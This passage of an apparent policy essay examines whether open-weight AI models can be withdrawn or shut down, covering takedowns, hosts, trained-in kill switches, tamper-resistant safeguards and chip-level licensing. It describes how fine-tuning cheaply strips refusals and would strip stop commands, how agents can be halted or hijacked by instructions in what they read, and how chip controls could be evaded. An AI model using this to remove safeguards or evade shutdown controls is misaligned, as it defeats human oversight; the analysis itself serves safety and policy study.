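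The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, released in August 2022 with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, reserves the developer's right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model in violation of this License". The developer may also update the model "through electronic means", and users are supposed to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

Nothing in the Stable Diffusion files let the developer restrict the model remotely. A person could download it, disconnect the computer and generate images for years. Lime Wire, by contrast, had a working mechanism, although the GPL has no clause about remote restriction. If a developer later built such a mechanism for a model and persuaded users to install it, the OpenRAIL-M clause might still have some legal value, because the developer could argue that users had agreed to the restriction in advance.

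When Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out in November 2022, many users stayed with version 1.5, partly because the newer model was worse at imitating particular artists and its makers had filtered adult images out of the training data. Lime Wire, by contrast, had been able to force people to upgrade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that open-weight developers can't guarantee that users will adopt an update, whereas the host of a closed model can fix it for everyone.

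### Taking down the download page

Runway, an AI company that had helped create Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 of the model on Hugging Face in October 2022. In late August 2024 it deleted the model and its other pages there without a public explanation. Many programs downloaded the model from that address the first time they ran, so they now failed on new computers but generally kept working on computers that had already saved a copy. Other users soon uploaded a copy to Hugging Face under almost the same name, which the licence allowed, and programmers could fix a broken program by changing one line.

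Runway may not have minded the copies, so its case is a weak test of whether a developer can withdraw a model. A better test came in April 2024, when a Microsoft team released a language model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, saying it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. By then users had downloaded the weights, and they uploaded them again under the permissive licence Microsoft had chosen. The withdrawal failed even though Microsoft had a safety reason, ample resources and acted within about a day.

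According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can get a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. Similarly, most people who lost LimeWire don't seem to have looked for FrostWire.

The original page is only one of many sources for a popular model. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had counted more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family by mid-2026, and that developers were adding 180 to 210 more each day. Individuals and small groups do much of this work. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, as they quantised, adapted and redistributed other people's models.

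Some of these derivatives would survive a takedown better than others. A quantised version or a full fine-tune contains a complete set of weights and works without the original. An adapter contains only a small set of changes, so a new user would still have to find a copy of the original model to use it.

Hugging Face could remove many of a withdrawn model's derivatives. Uploaders usually label a model with the one it came from, and *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used these labels to track how model families spread. The site could use the same labels to find what to delete. But an uploader who wanted to avoid a takedown could leave the label off, and other sites, such as ModelScope in China, also distribute models.

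Nobody knows how many copies a takedown would leave behind. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. This is not a count of new users, because Hugging Face counts every request for the model's files, including repeated requests from automated tests, as Lambert and Brand explain. They also note that a company can download a model once and run it on a large scale without appearing in the figures again. In April 2025 OpenAI undid a faulty update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, by restoring the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, since it has no list of the people who hold copies.

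### Asking hosts to stop

Many people use open-weight models without downloading anything. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish managed hosting, where another company runs the model, from local hosting, where the model runs on the user's own hardware. Between the two, a user can rent computers from a cloud provider and install the model on them.

A company that offers managed hosting can withdraw a model about as easily as Anthropic withdrew Fable, because it knows which models it serves and can refuse requests for any of them. A cloud provider that only rents out computers can close a customer's account, but it would first have to find out what the customer was running. When users run the model on their own computers, there is no hosting provider that could withdraw it.

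The developer also has little power to make hosts cooperate. Z.ai had already given every host permission to serve GLM-5.2, and Meta could end a host's Llama licence only for a breach. Hosts might cooperate anyway, to keep on good terms with the developer or to avoid bad publicity, but some hosts kept serving WizardLM-2 long after Microsoft took it down.

A government could order the hosts within its jurisdiction to stop, but not others. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models received 72.7% of open-model traffic in January 2026 on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts. Constellation Research notes that an American company may well be serving a Chinese model. A Chinese order could therefore close Z.ai's own service but leave American hosts running GLM-5.2, and an American order could do the reverse.

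Customised models also complicate withdrawal. According to Constellation Research, Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, says over 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. To withdraw a base model completely, a host like Fireworks would have to trace which customers' models came from it and switch those off too, including some that customers had built products on.

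### How much use runs through hosts

Hosted use of open-weight models has grown fast in 2026. On Vercel's gateway, which gives software developers access to many AI models, open-weight models handled about 11% of traffic in April, 29% in June and a record 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research. This traffic is measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Together AI, another host, says it serves more than 400 trillion tokens a month, and Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion a day, or roughly 1,200 trillion a month.

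Price probably explains more of this growth than the Fable shutdown does. Vercel found that daily use of GLM-5.2 on its gateway rose about fiftyfold between 16 June and the end of the month, while Fable was unavailable. But GLM-5.2 had only just arrived, so its use started from almost nothing, and it cost about a fifth as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Open-weight models also kept gaining share on the gateway for weeks after Fable came back.

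None of these numbers count the use of models that people run on their own machines. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, criticizes research based on OpenRouter for this omission. Models with fewer than 15 billion weights can run on ordinary consumer hardware, so hosts may have no record of much of their use.

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* does not report how many developers used open models through a host. It covers 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79% used open models, and 51% of that group, or about 40% of everyone surveyed, ran them in a finished product. The developers did complain about deploying and maintaining open models and paying for the infrastructure, which are problems that a host handles for them.

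The split between hosted and local use probably depends heavily on a model's size. About 75% of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Automated downloads inflate this figure, particularly for small models, but it still suggests that many people choose models they could run at home. If every host dropped one of these models, people already running it locally would be unaffected.

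Large models are much harder to run privately. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each:

8 × $25,000 = $200,000, before the cost of servers and electricity.

Memory was still a key barrier to running models in late 2026, according to *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026). An organisation serving many people at once needs more memory because the software must also keep track of each conversation. The paper holds parts of the model outside the graphics chips' memory, and techniques like this let people run models on cheaper hardware.

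Most use of the largest open-weight models therefore probably runs through hosts or rented computers, though nobody seems to have measured it. If so, withdrawal by hosts would most affect the most capable models, which are also the ones a government is most likely to worry about. A small business that relied on a host for GLM-5.2 would probably switch to another model. A well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence agency could afford the $200,000 and would count among the users who find another copy in the earlier formula for remaining use.

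### Why a saved copy keeps working

Old copies of LimeWire got worse after the shutdown because they depended on other people to share files and block spam. A language model on a disk has no such dependence, so if every other user deleted GLM-5.2, the remaining copy would answer questions just as well as before. Solaiman and colleagues list this stability among the benefits of local hosting, noting that the user keeps the same version and has no external dependencies.

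A downloaded copy of a model becomes outdated. It lacks information about events after its training data ends, unless the user supplies newer documents or fine-tunes it, and newer models overtake it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Open-weight models have stayed that close only because developers keep releasing new ones, so someone left with a single old model would fall further behind every month.

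If a developer stops publishing new models, an organisation can go on training the weights it has. But to rebuild the model with different data or a new architecture, it needs material that the developer may never have released. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues that organisations should use models whose training data and methods are public as well as the weights, calls this a possible "dead end". Stopping publication therefore puts pressure on businesses that rely on the developer's models, and many would eventually move to something else.

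The pressure to switch to newer models works slowly and does little to prevent misuse. An old model becomes less valuable to a business as competitors adopt better ones, but someone who wants to write malicious software only needs a model that is good enough for the job. A model that could help attack a particular system in 2026 can still do so in 2028 if nobody has fixed the system by then.

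## Can a kill switch be trained into the weights?

A developer can train a model to stop answering when a particular phrase appears in its input. But whoever runs the model controls that input, so they can keep the phrase out, and they can also retrain the model to ignore it. Most research addresses the retraining problem. In the best result so far, small models with little knowledge of one dangerous subject gained little more from 10,000 steps of retraining, which probably cost about $200. Nobody seems to have shown that a stop command can last in a model whose weights are public.

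### Refusing, resisting retraining and stopping

People often use the word "safeguard" for three different goals:

- A model that refuses harmful requests will turn down, for example, a request for help with making a weapon. Most large developers train their models to do this.
- A model that resists retraining keeps a restriction when someone tries to train it away. Researchers call such a restriction a tamper-resistant safeguard.
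- A model that stops on command works normally until its developer sends a signal, and then stops working.

A model has a kill switch only if it stops on command. Z.ai could train GLM-5.2 to refuse every request about weapons and still have no way to stop someone from using it to write software. A tamper-resistant safeguard restricts everybody from the day of release, and the developer can't turn it on later, so it isn't a kill switch either. But a stop command would need tamper resistance to survive in public weights, so the research on retraining shows how long one might last.

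### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. Someone collects examples of the output they want, and training software measures how far the model's predictions are from them. The software then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The slope is how quickly the error rises as that weight increases, and the learning rate keeps each change small. If a weight is 0.5, its slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.00001, the new weight is 0.49998. Each such update, based on a small batch of examples, is called a step. Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by how many steps it survives.

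Companies fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, such as teaching them the vocabulary of a particular trade. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, and fewer than 100 examples can be enough to reverse a model's safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This is likely because safety training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. A stop command would also be a learned behaviour, so it would probably have the same weakness.

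### Why a stop command needs a channel

Weights can't open a network connection. A model's output depends on the weights, the input and usually some random numbers supplied by the inference software, so a developer's shutdown signal has no effect unless it appears in the input. To shut down an offline model, its owner would have to type in the shutdown phrase.

Even that would have no lasting effect, because running a model does not change its weights. The owner could start a new conversation without the phrase and carry on. LimeWire, by contrast, would not run again after it had closed.

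A timer like the one in Zcash's old client would not need a message to trigger it, but a model has no clock. It can get today's date only from its input, and the person running it can leave the date out or supply a false one.

A developer could also reverse the design and train the model to work only when its input contains a current code. The developer would publish a new code every month and stop publishing them to shut the model down. But the model would still depend on its input for the date, so someone who kept the code for December 2026 could go on using it in 2028 by also telling the model that it was December 2026.

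A stop phrase would also create a security problem. An attacker who learned the phrase could put it in an email and disable any company's AI assistant that read the message. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a study of hidden behaviour trained into models, argues more generally that a prompt able to disable such behaviour would be "a remote kill switch" and therefore a vulnerability. Lime Wire's signed settings file avoided this problem, but anyone who has seen a fixed phrase can reuse it, like a password.

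AI agents are a partial exception. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by browsing websites or sending messages. An agent that reads the open web gets some of its input from people other than its operator, so a stop message on a web page might reach it.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tested four ways of stopping malicious agents from the outside. One was to put instructions in the material that the agent reads. Among agents that could handle images as well as text, this worked 84% of the time with Grok-4.3 and 62% with GPT-5.2, both closed models. With the open-weight models, it worked 68% of the time for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 18% for Gemma 4 31B. The other three methods did worse on both open-weight models, and none got above 34%.

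A success rate of 68% is far better than a developer could expect with an offline model. But the agent has to visit the right page, and its operator can filter what it reads or fine-tune it to ignore such messages. Security researchers also want to close this channel, because criminals can use it to hijack other people's agents. As models get better at ignoring instructions from strangers, they will probably ignore stop messages too.

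### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

The name of an early proposal, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues' *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), suggests a model that wipes itself. The actual aim was more modest. The researchers wanted a released model to be no more useful for a chosen harmful task than a model with no training at all. They measured the attacker's advantage roughly as

advantage = best result from fine-tuning the released model − best result from training an untrained model on the same data.

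The safeguard works if the advantage is zero or less. To achieve this, the developer trains the model against a simulated attacker. In each round, the attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task. The developer's software then adjusts the original weights so that the attacker would have done worse, while keeping the model good at its intended job.

Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a language model with only about 4 million weights. They wanted it to identify people's professions, but not their gender, from short biographies, and they replaced the pronouns with "they" to make gender harder to guess. After 50,000 rounds of training, they made 50 attempts to fine-tune the model to predict gender, each up to 1,000 steps long. Even in the best attempt, the protected model did about as badly on gender as an untrained one, and it could still identify professions.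 This was a small test with one narrow task. They left hiding self-destruct triggers inside a model to future work.

Two years later, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) applied a similar method, called TAR, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The researchers tried to suppress the model's knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They tested it with multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous material, where guessing would score 25%.

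The unprotected model scored 70.5% on biosecurity, and TAR lowered this to 28.1%. The team then attacked the model in 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning, and the average score rose only to 35.2%. Under the same attacks, the score for an older method called RMU rose from 31.2% to 64.9%, so its protection was almost gone.

TAR lowered the model's general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average. It was also less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, harmful requests got through 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

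An average score is a poor guide to security, because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of TAR's own tests five times each, varying only the randomness in training. In the attacker's best run of each test, the biosecurity score passed 60%, close to the unprotected model's.

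Qi and colleagues found the same problem with another safeguard, RepNoise. Its developers had reported that a model with 7 billion weights still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. When Qi's team reran the tests, the worst results at two of the training settings were almost the same as for a model without RepNoise. The tests were fair because they used only the kinds of attack that the developers had said their safeguards could resist.

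Qi and colleagues also found that TAR damaged the model more than its developers had noticed. The model's score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school maths problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming. It often produced nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions like "What is microbiology?" An earlier version handled such questions better, but it scored above 45% on the biosecurity test when the questions came in a normal chat format, so it still had some of the knowledge that TAR was meant to suppress.

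### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

TAR was meant to suppress knowledge that a model had already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from learning it. They searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list connected with dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed all of these documents, 8–9% of the total. A gentler version passed some of them to a second program, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

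They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering, and tried to teach the filtered ones the missing biology. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as the older safeguards had lasted. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

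The filtered models also did not regain the missing knowledge when the team fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal handling of dangerous topics. A company that adapts a model to its own work could therefore remove some safeguards without meaning to.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in its input, though. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models could answer questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

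Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain virology but not to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. This is a serious limit for a kill switch, because stopping on command is a behaviour, and removing documents from the training data would not teach it to a model. Developers also have to choose what to filter before training begins, whereas a kill switch is meant to let them decide after release.

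The models in this experiment were small and not especially capable. Casper and colleagues note that another team found filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. How well filtering works probably depends a good deal on how thorough the filter is and how closely the unwanted knowledge is tied to useful knowledge.

### Results from 2026

Refusals did badly in *TamperBench*, a much broader test by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026). They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full and convincing help). To make sure the tampered models were still useful, they counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth.

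At least one attack produced a score above 0.74 on each of the 21 models, which included five versions of Llama 3 with extra safeguards, one of them TAR. This doesn't contradict the *Deep Ignorance* result, because Hossain and colleagues tested whether models would still refuse, not whether they lacked dangerous knowledge.

Developers often report that their safeguards last for thousands or tens of thousands of steps. In a March 2026 review of the field, Casper and colleagues found that the best result confirmed by outside testers was only several hundred steps. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the developers' attacks on their own models.

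Counting fine-tuning steps may also make safeguards look stronger than they are. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to fine-tune it, since they can manipulate its prompts or internal calculations with far fewer resources. A safeguard that survives 10,000 steps of fine-tuning could still fail against these methods.

Researchers are still looking for better defences. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) is about why defences erode as fine-tuning continues, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tries rehearsing attacks on a larger scale during training.

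### Public models without safeguards

The closest equivalent to a LimeWire fork is a copy of an open-weight model that someone has changed so that it no longer refuses requests. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper said that searching Hugging Face for two common labels turned up about 7,000 models that people had fine-tuned to have no safeguards.

This count is rough. It probably includes many versions of the same model in different sizes and formats, and it misses any model whose uploader didn't use either label. It also doesn't measure how many people use the models. Still, a person who wanted an unrestricted model in 2025 had thousands of downloads to choose from, whereas LimeWire had only a handful of known forks.

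At least some of these copies work as labelled. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reported a test of 27 models in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). His team asked for help with terrorist activities in a single message, without trying to trick the model. Across all the models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Two of the models, public copies with their safety training removed, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

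Removing safeguards can make a model worse at other things, according to Hadley, so these copies have a drawback, as LimeWire's forks did. But removing them can be cheap. He cites an experiment that cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1% for less than $200.

Developers rarely publish attempts to remove the safeguards from their own open-weight models. Hadley knew of no major release whose developer had done so. That may be slightly too strong, since Casper and colleagues name gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release.

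Models modified to remove refusals are only an indirect guide to what would happen to a kill switch. Those refusals got in the way every day, whereas a kill switch would do nothing until the developer used it, so fewer people might bother to remove it in advance. But anyone who left it in would still have the weights on their computer after the developer used it, and could remove it then.

### Must a trained-in switch fail?

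Any trained-in kill switch can in principle be removed, because a person who has the weights can change every one of them. In the extreme case, they could replace all the weights, which amounts to training a new model. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

But the argument doesn't show how much removal would cost. If removing a switch cost as much as training a new model, the switch would succeed by Henderson and colleagues' definition. Nobody seems to have proved that such a switch is impossible. Casper and colleagues suggest only that there "might be fundamental limitations" on what developers can do to a model after its main training.

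The record of failure is strong evidence, especially for refusals, but not proof. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tried a different approach and got more than ten times as far as the few hundred steps that earlier results suggested were the limit for any safeguard.

A model that runs offline has no channel for receiving a stop command. This is a bigger obstacle than retraining, and better tamper resistance would not solve it. An agent that reads the web could receive the command, so the outcome depends on how hard the command is to remove or filter out.

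A safeguard can also be useful without being permanent. Qi and colleagues compare it to a safe with a TL-15 rating, which means an expert with common burglary tools needs at least 15 minutes to break in, so a buyer knows how much protection the safe gives. A model's developer could publish a similar rating, such as the amount of money an attacker would have to spend to defeat the safeguard.

At present, the rating would be low. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues report running each attack for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which fits that estimate if each chip cost around $6 per hour. The filtered models were still resisting at that point, so removal would cost at least $200.

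O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data could be harder to get than computing power, and note that the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity material used in tests like theirs cost more than $200,000 to produce. Someone who wanted to restore real weapons knowledge might have to pay experts to write it down. But this would only make it harder to restore knowledge the model lacks. To remove a stop command, an attacker would need examples of the model carrying on as normal, which they could produce by running it.

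The cost of computing also falls every year. The forum post works out what it would take to keep the price of removal above $10,000 for three years. If only hardware improves, by 1.4 times a year, the safeguard has to cost

$10,000 × 1.4³ = about $27,000 to remove today.

If training methods improve as well, so that costs fall by 4.2 times a year, the figure is

$10,000 × 4.2³ = about $740,000.

The higher figure probably overstates how much cheaper removal itself will become. Much of the progress in training methods makes new models cheaper to build, but it may not make an old one much cheaper to retrain. However, an attacker who can cheaply build or download an equally good new model doesn't need to remove the kill switch from the old one.

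Larger models might be harder to retrain. If the cost rose in proportion to size, a safeguard that costs $200 to remove from a model with 7 billion weights would cost $20,000 to remove from one with 700 billion. If it rose only with the square root of size, removal would cost $2,000. The post reports finding no published measurements of how the cost grows. It might not grow much, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples.

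Even $20,000 would deter fewer people than it might seem, because only one person has to pay it and upload the altered model for everyone else to download for free. Most people who used LimeWire Pirate Edition could not have made it themselves, but they could download it once someone else had.

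## Can chips or withheld components enforce a shutdown?

Nobody has shown how to build a lasting kill switch into a model's weights, but weights are useless without a chip to run them. A government could require AI chips to stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. A developer could also publish an encrypted or incomplete model and withhold the key or the missing part. Either method could stop a model on computers that the developer doesn't own. But it's hard to make a chip shut down for only one model, and a model that can't run without its developer's permission is hardly open-weight.

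### How offline licensing works

In January 2024 two American think tanks, RAND and CNAS, proposed that AI chips should need a licence to keep running. RAND called this offline licensing. CNAS (2024) described a security module on the chip that would depend on "a periodically renewed license key" from the manufacturer or a regulator. It compared this to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and noted that some companies already sell hardware with this kind of licence.

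Engineers have since worked out the details. In one design:

1. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licence issuer.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence containing that number and an allowance, such as 30 days of use.
3. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature and the number.
4. If both are correct, the chip adds the allowance to a counter.
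5. The counter falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops until it gets another licence.

The chip never has to connect to the internet, since the owner could bring the licence on a memory stick. It doesn't need to know the date either, because it can count its own clock cycles. For a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, 30 days of use is

30 × 86,400 seconds × 1.5 billion = about 3.9 million billion cycles.

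The random number prevents cheating. Without it, an owner could load the same licence every month or copy it to other chips.

A LimeWire fork could escape shutdown by ignoring the settings file that carried the signal to stop. A licensed chip instead needs a signal to keep running, so an owner who blocks the issuer's messages only lets the chip's allowance run out. With a 30-day allowance, though, the chip could run for up to 30 days after the issuer decided to stop it. A one-day allowance would shorten that delay, but a fault at the issuer could then stop every chip within a day.

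Removing the switch would also be harder than it was in LimeWire, where one programmer could delete the code and share the result with everyone else. Someone who defeats a chip's security by physically altering it has to repeat the work on every other chip. A flaw in the chip's firmware (its built-in software) would be more serious, because an attacker could exploit it on every chip of that type. One later design therefore puts thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks the licence and can block essential operations. Nobody has yet shown that such a chip would withstand attack by a well-equipped owner, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats tamper resistance as an open problem.

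### What a chip can recognise

Offline licensing switches off a machine regardless of what it is running. If a government wanted to stop only GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, the chip would have to identify it. The chip runs GLM-5.2 as a long series of multiplications, much like those of most other large models. The chip could compare the weights with a list of banned files, but changing a single weight would defeat an exact match.

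In *Interim Report* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe a more ambitious proposal, called a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG. Its two main parts would be a second processor next to the AI chip, which would monitor the chip's work and could block anything that breaks a set of rules, and a sealed enclosure, which would protect both and disable them if someone tried to open it. The guarantee is "flexible" because the parties to an agreement could update the rules later.

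In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) saw the greatest advantage in international agreements, where rival governments could check each other's chips without having to trust each other. Such checks suit rules about quantities, such as a limit on the computing used in one training run, because the second processor can count operations. It would have much more trouble deciding whether a set of weights is a disguised copy of GLM-5.2.

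A chip could instead refuse to run any model without an approved signature. That would block disguised copies, but also every harmless model not yet approved. Developers upload hundreds of modified models a day, so an approval office would have a heavy workload. A government could limit the rule to the largest models, but that would give people a reason to split a model up or make it look smaller.

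### Chips that people already own

CNAS thought that a firmware update could deliver early versions of its licence, though the stronger designs need new chips. Owners would have little reason to install such an update. A chip maker could include the licence in an ordinary upgrade, as Lime Wire did with its disabling code, but a data centre that had spent millions of dollars on chips would probably check what the upgrade contained before installing it.

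Old chips would therefore keep running unlicensed models for years. Suppose that every new chip had the switch from 2028, and that owners retired a quarter of the remaining old chips each year. After three years,

0.75³ = 42% of the old chips would still be in use.

These figures are invented. New chips are usually much faster, so the old ones would make up less than 42% of computing power. But a group that only wants to run one existing model doesn't need the newest hardware.

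CNAS also wanted to limit the mechanisms mainly to specialised data-centre chips. This would exclude people's laptops and game consoles, and the smaller models that run on them, so licensing could have the most effect on the largest models.

### Nvidia's rejection of kill switches

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected the whole idea in August 2025. A week earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over its H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and "remotely shut down the technology". The regulator published no evidence. American politicians were proposing location tracking at the time, and the regulator may have mistaken a proposal for an existing feature.

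In its reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features and argued that they never should. It said a built-in switch would be a "single point of failure" that hackers could attack, in products that also run hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. Nvidia did not object to tools like a phone's remote wipe, because users control them and can choose not to have them. It published the reply in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

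Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since it wanted Chinese customers to keep buying the H20, but that doesn't make the security argument wrong. Chinese buyers would have good reason to avoid a chip that the US government could turn off, and French buyers might too.

Nvidia's historical example, the Clipper Chip, is less convincing. The US government introduced this encryption chip in 1993 and could unlock its messages with stored keys. Nvidia says that researchers found flaws which malicious parties could exploit. But the best-known flaw, which the computer scientist Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption and block the government's access. The example is better evidence that people may evade a built-in control than that hackers will take it over.

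### What a thief could do with the signing key

Whoever holds the key that signs messages to the chips has power over all of them. The usual objection to hardware kill switches is that a thief or a hostile government could steal the key and disable a country's AI chips at once.

Whether an attacker could shut down the chips depends on the design. If the chips obey a signed command to stop, as LimeWire did, a stolen key is enough. Under offline licensing, chips need renewed licences to keep running, so a thief with the key could issue new licences and keep chips running against the issuer's wishes. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to prevent the issuer from sending renewals, for example by destroying its key or disabling its computers. The chips would then stop as their licences ran out, and the issuer would have until then to recover.

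FlexHEGs bring back the first danger because their rules can change. Someone who could sign a rule update could order every chip to refuse all work. Chip makers already face a similar risk with ordinary firmware, which they also sign. In 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates. Other criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia software. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them.

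One reply from supporters of hardware controls is that companies already use such mechanisms widely without disaster. A later paper from CNAS (2024) cites the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised apps, and Google, which remotely checks that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. These examples show that a company can protect an important key for years, but neither gives an outside party the power to shut down somebody else's data centre. That power would make the key a more attractive target.

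Another reply is to divide the key. The issuer could create five partial keys, give them to different organisations and require any three to sign each licence. A thief would then have to steal three keys, and the issuer could still renew licences if two were lost. But requiring more signatures makes theft harder at the expense of protection against loss. If a licence needs four signatures out of five, a thief has to steal four keys, but a saboteur can stop all renewals by destroying two.

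Long allowances and a gradual slowdown would also limit the damage from an attack, but they would make the shutdown slower when the government wants one. The objection is strongest against a switch that acts immediately on every chip, which is probably what a government would want in an emergency.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

In late 2026 the US is much closer to requiring chips to report their location than to requiring an off switch. On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips ("neoclouds") will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to US auditors. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. The company gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification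 for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

The tool estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a message within that time, the round trip was at most 200 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer if the chip signs the answer with its own secret key. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country.

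Fleet Intelligence is consistent with Nvidia's 2025 denial, because the announcement describes no ability to disable a chip. But Nvidia had defended such software as optional, and it will now be required for some customers. A chip that regularly proves its identity over a network also has the channel that a kill switch needs, as LimeWire did before it had the disabling code. Nvidia has announced no plan to add such code.

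The Chip Security Act would put such checks into law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop people smuggling advanced chips to China. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged the smuggling problem at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would count as one. Rehman, who has no legal background, worries that owners could move smuggled chips before an inspector arrived. The bill also allows software or hardware checks, so its strictness would depend on the department.

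Accounts conflict on whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia didn't confirm it, but the company's announcement two weeks later makes it easy to believe.

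The bill was not yet law in early December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill along with two other measures on chip exports, and that the last senator whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably pass too. It would help the government find a smuggled chip but, as Faisal describes it, would not require anyone to be able to turn the chip off.

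### Encrypting the weights or keeping some back

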